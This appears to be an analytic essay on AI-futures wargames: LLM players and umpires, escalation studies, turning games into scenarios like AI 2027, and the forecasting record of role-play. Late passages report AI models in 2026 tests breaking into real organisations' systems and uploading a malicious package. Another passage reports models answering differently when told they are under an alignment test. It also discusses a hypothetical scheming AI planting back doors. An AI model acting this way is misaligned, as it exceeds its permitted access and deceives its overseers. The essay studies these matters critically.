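*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a free program that can do all of these jobs. Hogan and Brennen work at IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Players in Snow Globe can write whatever they like, whereas earlier automated wargames mostly gave players a fixed list of moves.

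The program keeps a running text record of the game. At the start of each move, a moderator program called the *control* sends each player the record, or only the parts that player should know, and prompts them to say what they do in response. A human can answer through a web page. Otherwise a language model answers, using a short description of its character. If players form a team, each answers separately and the leader combines the answers into one.

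The control then has a model combine all the plans into a story of the next month. Adding the three words "Include unexpected consequences" to the model's instructions produces events that no leader ordered, such as riots or defections. The story goes into the record and the next move begins. Nobody sets odds or rolls a die, so the record doesn't show how close a plan came to failing. Hogan and Brennen found that the weaker stories repeated the previous move or attributed plans to players who had never made them.

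One of their examples is *HAIWIRE*, an exercise about AI incidents in which a single model plays a company's whole management. In the game they print, the company's chess-playing robot has broken its seven-year-old opponent's finger. The model replies with six measures, including an apology, an investigation and better safety training. On the next card, employees are furious because they learned about the accident online, and the model promises open forums and regular press releases.

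The run takes less than a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small group of people. But the managers played by the model never have to choose between their measures. None of them asks whether apologizing would mean admitting liability or what a recall would cost, though a real management team would probably spend most of its time on those questions.

In the other example, two invented countries quarrel over a province, and Hogan and Brennen ran the crisis 20 times with each of three pairs of leaders. War broke out once between two leaders told to avoid it at all costs, four times when a hawk replaced one of them, and 14 times between two hawks. The hawks' instructions explicitly allowed them to start a war, so this mainly shows that the model followed them. The difference between one war and four could easily be chance. Still, using a language model made it practical to run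 the same crisis 60 times, which few organisers could persuade people to do.

### A model as adviser and as adversary

In April 2025, six people played a game about a fictional geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant in Snow Globe. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025) describe the game in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, published in the CIA's journal. Players chose from assistants with different temperaments, including a pacifist, an aggressor and a strategist, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used the assistants to understand the situation, look up facts, compare courses of action and draft recommendations.

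Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four of the six players answered the survey, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents said their assistant seemed accurate, but only one player, who had much more practice at writing prompts than the others, had asked an assistant for its sources. Nobody played without an assistant, so the game can't show whether the advice improved anyone's decisions.

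Shared advice may also make the teams more alike. In an earlier trial, assistants tailored to individual players behaved in surprisingly similar ways. Brennan and colleagues also found that a smaller model often recommended negotiation even when this didn't suit its assigned character. If the Washington and Beijing teams consult the same model, their plans may fit together better than real rivals' plans would.

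ChatGPT played Russia in the Arctic game run by the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played against it for five turns. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Each turn, the model had to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation before making one national decision.

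When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest to the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic oil exports and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Some allies wanted to continue, while others feared losing the public argument. RAND's second turn is written in advance, so it can't be adapted to players' moves in this way.

The model also made mistakes. It justified a "safety zone" by citing a convention that doesn't provide for one, and it offered Poland better terms on liquefied gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. Latvia's attaché caught the first error during play. In a game set in 2028, players would often miss a similar error about AI because they would have nothing to check it against.

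Outside experts on Russia found the model too measured, since it never made a direct nuclear threat. NSI thinks its prompt, which penalised escalation, was partly responsible. Some participants complained that the pressure kept rising whatever NATO did. No human team played Russia in a parallel game, so the experts could compare the model only with their own view of how the Kremlin behaves.

### Putting a model in charge

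In Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, a language model is the umpire. Five teams each submit one to three secret actions per round, and the model works out the consequences, narrates them and updates each team's private scores. This avoids the time pressure that forces human facilitators into hasty rulings. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same actions submitted twice could lead to different outcomes. The game therefore probably involves luck, with odds the players can't see, although its rules say it has no dice and no luck.

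*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for a developer that apparently dates from 2025, proposes an online version of the AI Futures Project's exercise. Models could play the other characters, so that nobody would have to facilitate. The group hoped that millions of people would eventually play, but as of early December 2026, the game doesn't appear to have come out. An online game may also teach players less, since Intelligence Rising's designers told Axios that their board game was more instructive than their online version.

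In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested how consistent a model is as an umpire. He took 378 actions from nine runs of a matrix-style game about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players' actions were scripted, and Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire.

In one case, a player gave an action a 60 percent chance of success, and the 20-sided die showed 10. Under the written rules the action needed a 9 and had a bonus of 2, so it succeeded. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was allowed to set the target, it used 12 with no bonus, so the action failed.

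Epstein then had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rule on the same actions again. When the models set targets freely, 14 to 16 percent of outcomes changed, or about six of the 42 in each game, compared with 3 to 6 percent, or one to three per game, when they could only adjust a target from the rulebook. Switching models changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than running the same model twice, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. An organiser who wants consistent rulings should probably write better rules before looking for a better model.

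This kind of inconsistency is easy to miss. Using a panel of four models instead of the rulebook changed 40 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the total number of successes rose by only eight. The four models' 1,511 rulings included no statement of uncertainty.

Whether a changed ruling affects one of the story's conclusions depends largely on how many rulings that conclusion rests on. One of the game's published findings, that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, rested on 15 rulings and appeared in six to nine of the nine games, depending on the umpire. Another, that the players adopted a condition for releasing future agents, rested on 190 rulings. It appeared in all nine games with every umpire, except that it was missing from one game when Gemini ruled freely a second time.

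Epstein had no human umpires rule on the same actions, so nobody knows whether they would be more consistent. An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI in wargames should be judged against human play, not perfection. This is reasonable, and Dstl's complaint that human umpires judge similar actions differently suggests that the standard isn't very high.

A player's accent or nerves can't affect a model that reads written arguments, but polished writing may still sway it. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) describes a test for this based on a horror role-playing game. The model must decide whether an action needs a dice roll, and the same action is described in different styles, some of them designed to persuade. An organiser could test a model umpire in the same way by presenting the arguments about inspectors in different styles.

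### How models play compared with people

Early studies suggested that language models were reckless players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which models played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 options. All five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes nuclear. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises another 2024 study, in which Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in both studies.

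Later results are mixed. Payne had three newer models play 21 nuclear crises against one another or themselves, and none ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 percent of those with a deadline. The crises also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the change. By contrast, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan exercise in which the human security council kept escalating while the AI council played defensively. These results give little basis for calling models in general more or less aggressive than people.

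*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with groups of students in four crisis games, using the same briefings and lists of actions. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Each list had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' 17 to 33 percent of the time, about as often as the models' choices did in the second round.

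Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler explanation is that the prompt they print requires the model to decide both rounds in one answer, whereas the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again. The prompt also has one model decide for every government, so no government can surprise another.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) uses a simplified race between AI companies. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which moves it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. The company in the lead at the end wins a large prize, but the more often it chose unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose everything. The paper compares 60 plays by each of seven language models with 340 plays by people in an earlier study.

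People chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 percent of the time, GPT-5-nano 17 percent, and one Gemini model 83 percent. Each model's play also varied much less than people's did. A computer sorted the plays into eleven common patterns, and human players showed all of them. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both starting with the two companies choosing safe development, so even a thousand runs of this race with Opus would probably miss most of what people do in it.

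Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the new state after a move only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do much better, but it is safer to keep score with ordinary software and use the model only for judgement.

### What many runs of one model can show

A designer may need about 140 games to test whether one rule makes governments fall behind. If people take four hours to play each game, that is 560 hours of play. If models finish a game in ten minutes, the same experiment takes about a day, and the designer can repeat it for each rule.

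But the result describes how that model plays under each rule. If the model tends to sign treaties, it will do so in run after run, and the repetition is little evidence that a government would sign. People at different tables at least have different careers and opinions, while runs of one model share the same training, even if one plays a general and another a diplomat.

That training may include published AI scenarios, and for a model trained since 2025 it may well include *AI 2027*. Contrary Research also takes its game's background from that scenario, including China's theft of a leading model in early 2027 and the discovery of a scheming AI later that year. If both events then happen in the game, the model may be repeating the scenario instead of working out what the players' choices lead to. Using a second model doesn't solve this if it was trained on the same scenario.

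To check for this, the organiser can give the model the opening situation without any players and have it write 50 continuations. Events that are just as common in these stories as in the games probably don't come from play. The organiser can also change the opening so that the published plot no longer fits, for instance by putting a Chinese company in the lead. If China still steals an American model that is worse than its own, the language model is probably repeating its training data.

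The wording of the prompt matters too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, had 20 models rate how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. He then added one sentence telling them that this was a test of their alignment with human values. The average fell from 21 to 7, and every model's score went down. Briefings for AI-futures games often mention alignment and safety tests, so they might make a model play an unusually peaceful president. An organiser could check this by also running the game with a briefing that avoids those words.

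The organiser should repeat any important result with models from several companies and report each model separately, because an average could hide disagreements. People then need to play some of the same situations. The simplest way is to stop a machine-run game just before the decision that matters and let human groups take over. Suppose China signs a pause in 80 percent of the machine runs but in only two of eight human groups. If people signed as often as the model, a result that low would occur about once in 800 tries, so the model would be a poor stand-in for those players. The organiser should choose at least some of these games at random, since the most dramatic runs may be the least typical.

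## Turning played games into written scenarios

To turn a game into a scenario, someone has to reduce hours of overlapping talk to a single story, often from memory. One player in the online game where Alphabet broke a treaty wrote up the game only a few days later, using notes and the chat history, and still warned that some details might be wrong or out of order.

### Keeping a record during play

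For each action, a notetaker should write down who acted, what they wanted to happen, why they thought it would work and whether the action was secret. The notetaker should also record the odds, the roll, the result the facilitator announced and any objections. In six turns of Intelligence Rising, four teams produce 48 policy actions and 24 research decisions. At 40 words each, those 72 entries would come to just under 3,000 words, which one person can type during the session if they have no other job.

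One entry from the online game might read: "United States asks Congress to accept Chinese leadership, to stop the race for AGI. Facilitator gives very low odds. Roll fails. Facilitator announces that the bill didn't pass." A proper log would also give the exact odds and the number rolled, which the published accounts leave out.

The facilitator shouldn't keep the log, because they are busy and their own contributions need recording too. A facilitator's passing remark about how other countries would react can change a player's mind as much as a formal ruling.

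Private conversations are the hardest part of a game to capture. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to follow the state of the world in online games, where players held many video calls at once and sent private messages. Organisers can save the messages and ask teams to write down any deal before the turn ends. Audio recordings would capture more, but players, especially officials, might speak less freely.

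### Asking players what they think happened

A debriefing works best if everyone first spends five minutes writing alone, so that the most confident speaker doesn't settle what happened for the whole group. Each person can name the decision that changed the story most, explain their part in it, and list anything they found hard to believe. The players then compare answers and reveal what they kept secret during the game. Interviews in the following weeks may bring out what players didn't want to say in front of their opponents. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences planned such interviews after its megagame.

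After the online game, the American player admitted to switching between modelling a real administration and playing an altruist who had infiltrated the government. The Chinese player thought they had focused too much on influence abroad, because real Chinese politicians care more about keeping their positions at home. The facilitator thought it would have been more realistic for Alphabet to break the treaty in secret.

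These comments cast doubt on how realistically three of the four teams behaved. The group published them below the facilitator's summary of events, so anyone who reads to the end will see them. If someone copies only the summary into a report, its readers won't see the doubts, and the story will seem like one that all the participants believed.

### One game, event by event

In the first turns of the online game, Alphabet hired researchers and developed products, while China invested secretly in cyber power and began working closely with Tencent. The United States proposed that everyone publish their safety research. Over about six years of game time, the proposal grew into the "Singapore Agreement", under which the United States would stop Alphabet from developing more powerful AI and China would stop Tencent. The name came from the voice channel where the players negotiated, but a scenario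 writer could explain it by setting the signing in Singapore.

After that came Alphabet's attempt at AGI, the Chinese attack, the American nuclear strike and China's eventual dominance.

The table shows where the main events came from.

| Event in the story | What happened in the game | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| China gains a large lead in cyber power | Its player had played before and invested heavily. The early rolls failed, but the investments still brought lasting benefits. | Player and facilitator |
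| Ships sink near Taiwan | China made a show of force. The facilitator announced the sinkings and suspended AI talks for the round. | Facilitator, after a player's move |
| The four teams sign a treaty | The players negotiated it, and China's player left out a promise not to hack. | Players |
| Other companies keep advancing AI | Nobody played these companies. | Facilitator |
| Alphabet openly pursues AGI | Its player wanted secrecy but didn't understand how secret actions worked. | Player |
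| China attacks Alphabet's headquarters | China's player had thought only of anonymous cyberattacks. In a private call, the facilitator mentioned that other countries would condone military force. | Player, after the facilitator's remark |
| A populist becomes president | Under the game's rules, dice decide elections, with odds that reflect events. | Dice and facilitator |
| Congress refuses to accept Chinese leadership | The facilitator gave the proposal a very low chance, and the roll failed. | Facilitator and dice |
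| Alphabet fails to build AGI | The attack left it with one unit of talent, and the roll failed. | Facilitator and dice |
| China's AI is safe | China spent years checking it, and then a ten-sided die decided. | Player and dice |

A polished scenario might say that voters, furious at the broken treaty, elected a populist, that Congress then rejected a Chinese peace plan, and that China's patience with safety testing paid off. Each clause gives a sensible cause but omits the die roll that decided the outcome. Public anger may well have improved the populist's odds, but with a different roll someone else would have become president. The American player suggests that having a populist president was one reason the peace plan had low odds in Congress, so the election also affected the next roll. Readers could take the scenario as a lesson about populism and war, even though much of what happened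 was luck.

The facilitator's remark about military force is even easier to leave out. Without it, the attack on Alphabet looks like evidence of what a government does when a rival is about to build AGI. China's player could have ignored the suggestion, and might have thought of an invasion anyway, but a reader who knows about the remark will give the attack less weight.

Writers can tell readers which events were decided by chance without spoiling the story. Adler mentions the dice roll before he describes playing the AI, and this doesn't make his account duller. A printed scenario could mark each turning point with a letter in the margin to show whether a player, the dice, the facilitator or the writer decided it, and give the odds in a note.

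### Filling the gaps

The writer's own additions need a label, because a continuous story includes things that nobody played. In the online game, the group assumed that the war left the rest of the world relatively unaffected. A novelist would have to explain how trade, food supplies and chip production survived a nuclear war between the two largest economies. A scenario writer can ask the players what they had in mind, invent an explanation and mark it as invented, or end the story earlier.

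Trying to write the explanation also tests the facilitator's ruling. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals run into difficulties when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they help, and a ruling can fail in the same way. If the writer can't describe how the rest of the world escaped the effects of the war, the ruling was probably wrong, and the writer should tell readers so rather than quietly fix the plot.

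Contradictions between accounts need similar care. In the facilitator's summary, Alphabet violated the agreement "unilaterally", but the American player and Alphabet's player both say that Washington had agreed to ignore some of the forbidden research. The nuclear strike appears in the facilitator's summary but in none of the three players' accounts. Picking the neatest version makes the story clearer, but a writer can note the disagreement in a single sentence.

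### Coding the games and choosing which to publish

With records from several games, an organiser can count events instead of relying on impressions. This is called *coding*, and it requires definitions that two people could apply in the same way. "A company breaks a signed agreement" is usable, but "trust collapses" is too vague. Coders also need separate codes for events that didn't happen and events that the notes don't cover. Otherwise, poorly recorded games will look more peaceful than they were.

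Two people who didn't run the games should code them separately. Suppose they read the records of 20 games to see whether companies raced, each answers yes for 16, and they agree on 16. That is 80 percent agreement, but two people answering at random, with yes 80 percent of the time, would agree on 68 percent of games. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here it is 12 percentage points divided by 32, or about 0.38, which is low enough that the organiser should rewrite the definition of racing and try again.

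Counting also protects against choosing games for their drama. The facilitator of the online game called it the most interesting and entertaining he had run since Intelligence Rising went online, which makes it worth reading about but gives no reason to think it was typical. Suppose treaties hold in 70 percent of an organiser's games and collapse in the rest. If the organiser runs ten games and writes up only the most dramatic, readers will see a treaty collapse 97 percent of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the ten games includes a collapse.

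The organiser can avoid favouring dramatic games by writing a paragraph about every game and choosing one at random to write up in full. If another game is too good to leave out, it can appear as well, with a note saying why the organiser chose it. The randomly chosen game may be dull, but a game in which governments negotiate for four hours and nothing dramatic happens still describes a possible future, and readers rarely hear about such games.

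### How three facilitators summarised 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had much thinner records than this for their study of Intelligence Rising. After each game, facilitators were supposed to fill in a form with the date, place, type of group and any changes to the format. They were also supposed to describe the story in four stages, from early to end, and rate how prominent eleven themes had been, including espionage and military threats. Facilitators returned the form for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the games, so at least 15 or so games had neither a form nor a report.

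The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, hadn't facilitated the games. He gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games, and the group settled on three questions: what decision makers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines recur, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' views. Each facilitator listed answers alone. Saeri then led a session in which they put all the answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into clusters and named the clusters. The twelve recurring patterns came out of that session.

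Separate lists were a good idea because they kept the first speaker from influencing what the others remembered. But the three had designed the game together and exchanged lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are "not independent of each other". The preprint by Gruetzemacher and colleagues says that "an independent party" ran the session. He was independent of the facilitation, but he also co-wrote the article.

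According to the published list of games, 33 of the 43 had only one of the three facilitators, so for most games the other two could not correct a faulty memory. Some of the facilitators' memories were nearly four years old. Facilitators may also have been more willing to fill in a form after an exciting session, so the forms may have reminded them mainly of exciting sessions.

The study is decent evidence that certain things happen in Intelligence Rising and that three experienced people thought them common, but it doesn't show how common they are. The article gives no numbers for phrases such as "in quite a few games", and it doesn't report the theme ratings from the 17 forms, which would have been the closest thing to a count. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that "personal and professional biases are introduced at several stages" but still expect the findings to be useful, and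 they are probably right on both counts. Publishing the 17 forms with clients' names removed would let other people check the findings.

RAND had notes from every run of its cyberattack exercise, so Smith and colleagues can report that players discussed who was responsible for the attack in all four runs and the public's reaction in two. This is better evidence of what came up, though the notetakers were looking mainly for key issues, missing capabilities and plans, and may have left out disagreements that fit none of these. RAND also wrote the exercise, took the notes and interpreted them, so this evidence has the same problem of independence.

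### What the exercises contributed to *AI 2027*

Four people at the AI Futures Project wrote the content of *AI 2027*, which isn't an account of any particular game. They started with the period up to mid-2025 and continued one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for a particular ending. After finishing a bleak one, they added a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome.

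The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Alexander recalls in Patel's podcast interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the scenario was a giant spreadsheet when he first read it. He says the team wanted the story to feel "earned", as in fiction, and that this was easy compared with being right.

The team drew on roughly 25 exercises and on comments from over 100 people. The AI Futures Project's own page puts the number of exercises at "more than a dozen" and says they have helped the project's thinking about how AGI might go. Neither account of the writing gives an example of an event that the team added, moved or dropped because of a game.

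Some of the scenario's plot was an input to the games, at least in the version the group described when the scenario came out. That version starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has already stolen it. The group reports that every game then includes cyberattacks, some include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a world war. The scenario has two endings, and readers can't tell how many of the games resembled either.

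One of the authors used the games to defend a specific part of the story. In the hopeful branch, the company restricts its most advanced AI after starting to suspect it. A reader asked why the AI hadn't already planted a back door, let a competitor steal a copy of it or manipulated the company's internal politics. The author thought this was the best objection so far, but replied that none of it had happened in the wargames, adding that the players may have lacked imagination. That possibility seriously weakens the reply, since no player can match a superintelligence.

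The games may have mattered less than the research. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credits the supplements, on subjects such as computing power and security, with turning the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution. The games probably helped more with working out how presidents and chief executives would respond to one another, which is hard to do in a spreadsheet. This is a guess, and the team could replace it with facts by publishing a list of what each exercise changed.

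A finished text is also hard to revise. Another author has explained that 2027 was his single most likely year for the central developments, but that his median was later. The team considered setting the story about a year later but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time without changing the implications much. This was a reasonable decision, but many readers took the date in the title as the team's central estimate.

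### What to publish with the scenario

A page or two of notes is enough to let readers judge a scenario based on games. At a minimum, it should include:

- how many games the organisers ran, how many they have records of, and how they chose the ones they wrote up;
- who played, who facilitated and who wrote the text, with any overlap between designers, facilitators and writers;
- the opening briefing, rules, scoring, turn length and end condition, and any changes between games;
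- the source of each turning point, with the odds and the roll if there was one;
- one line on how each of the other games ended, including the dull ones;
- events that participants found unrealistic, and decisions they made because of the score or the clock;
- whatever the writer invented, cut or moved.

Some scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, draw on many games without retelling any of them. A scenario of this kind can include a list of the changes its writers made because of the games, in place of the list of turning points. Organisers with confidential clients can write "an AI company, 2022" instead of the client's name.

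Organisers are more likely to hold back the rules than anything else, because they may still be working on them or want to sell the game. When the players of the online game published their accounts, one reader was keen to comment but said there was almost no useful feedback to give without the rules. A member of the group replied that many of the rules were still in development and known only to the developers.

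## How well games have anticipated events

The best evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from experiments by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. Different groups predicted how each dispute had ended by choosing from a list of three to six possible decisions.

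In one of the disputes, nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given junior doctors. Twenty-two groups of five people role-played the dispute, with two as managers, two as union negotiators and one as a mediator. The two sides had to accept the mediator if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Participants read their own roles before reading about the dispute. Afterwards, they chose the decision from a list that matched their group's settlement. Eighteen of the 22 groups chose the settlement that the real nurses and managers had reached.

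Other participants read the same papers and picked the outcome they thought most likely, which Green calls unaided judgement. Green also recruited game theorists, who study conflicts mathematically, and gave them as much time as they wanted. In the nurses' dispute, 68 percent of the unaided judgements and 50 percent of the game theorists' forecasts were correct, compared with 82 percent for the role-players.

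Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of the kinds game theorists had tried to predict: a grievance over a pay grade, a corporate takeover battle, and a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over Euphrates water. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, then tested the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. Participants thought about how each party would see the situation but didn't act it out.

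| Study | Conflicts | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role thinking | Interacting role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green's 2002 study | 6 | 27% | 28% | 37% | Not tested | 64% |
| Green's 2005 study | 8, including 5 from 2002 | 28% | 31% | 31% | Not tested | 62% |
| Green and Armstrong | 9 | 28% | Not tested | Not tested | 33% for students, 31% for naval postgraduates | 60% |

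These results surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 people, mostly academics, students and professionals, how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for student role-players.

The role-thinking result matters most for anyone choosing between a game and a written scenario. An author who works out alone what the US and Chinese governments would each do is role thinking, which was barely better than guessing in these tests. Students who knew little about the disputes did about twice as well when they had to deal with one another.

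### Weaknesses of the experiments

The 2005 comparison includes 105 role-play forecasts, but they cover only eight disputes. Role-players predicted the outcome more accurately than game theorists in all eight, which would happen by chance about once in 256 tries if the methods were equally good. Still, eight disputes are too few to show which kinds of conflict role-play predicts well. Role-play did worst on a protest by Dutch artists, where the government gave in to their demands. Only 29 percent of the role-play groups predicted this, although most of the others chose a similar outcome.

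Green acknowledges that choosing disputes with readily available information may have favoured some methods. The choice of cases did affect the game theorists' score. Their best result in 2002 was on a drug company's decision about a dangerous product, which they predicted correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for role-players. Green later dropped this case because Armstrong pointed out that the company's opponents weren't in the room, so there was no interaction to simulate. The reason is sensible, but removing the case lowers the game theorists' 2002 average from 37 to 28 percent.

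The list of options also helped the role-players, who saw it before they began and knew they would have to match their decision to one of the entries. For six of the eight disputes, the researchers compiled the list after the dispute was over, so they knew which outcome it had to include. But when five independent raters compared the lists with what had happened, most found no exact match in three of the eight cases.

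Nearly all the evidence comes from two collaborators, Green and Armstrong. In 2005 Green could find no comparable research by anyone else. He had earlier replied to critics in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green 2002), maintaining that their concerns didn't threaten his conclusion. He may be right, but independent researchers should test a method with such a large advantage.

### Why AI games are harder to test

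Avin and colleagues cite the role-thinking study to support using role-play to explore AI futures. They correctly say that role-play forecasts better "in certain situations", but an AI-futures game differs from those situations in several ways.

Green's groups predicted the outcome of one existing dispute, while players of Intelligence Rising create a chain of decisions over a decade or more, in which each decision changes the next. If a story depends on five decisions and players get each one right 62 percent of the time, they will get the whole story right in only about 9 percent of games. That is still far better than chance, since guessing from lists like Green's would get all five right about once in 580 tries.

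Players of an AI game also have no list of outcomes to choose from, so they can be wrong in many more ways. A facilitator and dice decide much of what happens, whereas Green's role-players settled matters among themselves. Radically transformative AI hasn't happened yet, so nobody can disguise a past case and see whether players reproduce it.

Organisers could still test parts of their games as Green did. For example, they could disguise a real dispute between a government and a telecoms company over access to customers' data, and use it to test whether people who play AI companies can predict how executives respond to official pressure. If they can't, their performance in a scenario set in 2030 deserves less trust.

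### The hits people remember

Wargamers often quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific during the Second World War. He said afterwards that students at the US Naval War College had played the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

This gave the college too much credit. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the navy, and so did the long range of Japanese torpedoes, which sank American ships in night battles around Guadalcanal. The games' more solid achievement was that they helped persuade officers that a fleet rushing across the Pacific would arrive too weak to win, and that they would have to capture bases on the way. Officers played well over a hundred games against Japan in the two decades before the war. With so many games, some were bound to resemble what happened, and an officer in 1935 couldn't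 have known which ones.

The SIGMA games of 1964 are a more impressive case. In the second, held that September, senior American officials and officers played out a bombing campaign against North Vietnam. The bombing failed to make the North give up, and the United States was drawn further into the war. President Johnson began sustained bombing the following March, with much the same result. However, George Ball, a senior State Department official who didn't play, had warned of this in a long memo in October 1964. That makes the game's forecast less valuable, because a forecast is most useful when well-informed people who didn't play would have got it wrong.

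In Crimson Contagion, which the US Department of Health and Human Services ran in 2019, the participants' behaviour was a better guide to the Covid-19 pandemic than the planners' scenario. The exercise resembled the pandemic that arrived within months because the planners had scripted an outbreak that began with tourists bringing a new virus home from China. They chose influenza, for which doctors already had antiviral drugs, instead of a coronavirus, and their model projected 586,000 American deaths. Covid eventually killed more than a million Americans. During the exercise, officials were unsure which agency was in charge and states struggled to get supplies, and both problems recurred in 2020.

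The wargames usually cited as successful forecasts are famous because something like them later happened. For four decades, NATO officers played games in which the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. The invasion never came, but hardly anyone lists those games as failed forecasts, reasonably enough, because they were meant to prepare for a war and not to predict one. By the same standard, a game meant only as preparation shouldn't count as a successful forecast if the war it depicts happens.

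Companies' stories are also a biased sample, because a company whose role-play was wrong has little reason to tell a researcher about it. Green opens his 2002 article with Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose managers role-played their competitors' behaviour in a new market. The executives ignored the result because it contradicted their own beliefs, but a manager later said the exercise had "foretold the future".

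Suppose organisers around the world run 300 games in a year, each with ten striking events, and each event has a 2 percent chance of coming true. About 60 of the 3,000 events would come true, which is enough to fill a book with apparent successes. But those successes can't show whether games predict events unless someone also counts the roughly 2,940 misses.

### What Intelligence Rising got right and wrong

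The designers of Intelligence Rising sped up AI progress in the game partly to persuade players that real progress might be fast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later judged, to their surprise, that this pace had been more accurate than their own median forecasts.

The game anticipated the pace of AI progress, but that pace was set by its designers and did not emerge from play. The match is also weak evidence of their skill as forecasters, because they exaggerated the pace for effect and the exaggeration proved more accurate than their honest estimate. If AI had stalled in 2021, the same exaggeration would have been badly wrong. The designers are also judging their own work, and they don't compare the date of each technology on their tree with the dates of real systems, so outsiders can't measure how close the match was.

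The designers' choice of companies was less accurate because they underestimated start-ups. They deserve some credit for assuming that only a few very well-funded developers could stay at the front, since OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on larger partners for money and computing power. The designers also allowed for AI products becoming hugely popular, but didn't specifically anticipate anything like ChatGPT.

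The players' behaviour is harder to score, since much of it concerns a level of AI that doesn't exist yet. Two patterns in the October 2024 preprint can be compared with later events.

In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted AI agreements. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. But the Republican platform had promised this the previous July, so anyone who had read it could have made the same forecast. The order was also domestic, whereas the games were mostly about trust and agreements between countries.

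The second is a common quarrel between the American government and technology companies over autonomous weapons. This happened on a large scale in 2026, when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026).

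In quite a few games, the companies agreed to develop the weapons in return for money or favourable policies, so the players anticipated the subject of the quarrel better than its course. They also had a precedent. Google's employees had protested in 2018 against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company had let the contract lapse. Even so, this is probably the best example of Intelligence Rising's players anticipating an event. The designers had put autonomous weapons on the technology tree, but no rule required companies to object to them.

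More of the players' forecasts can now be checked. The story of one game, played in September 2020, began that year, so the period covered by its first three two-year turns has passed. The facilitators' forms describe the early and middle stages of some games, so the project could compare those stages with what happened between 2020 and 2026. The comparison would have to include turns in which little happened and predicted events that did not occur, such as treaties that no government has signed.

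### RAND's rogue agents and the break-ins of 2026

RAND set its cyberattack exercise in late 2025 or early 2026. In the summer of 2026, AI companies began disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

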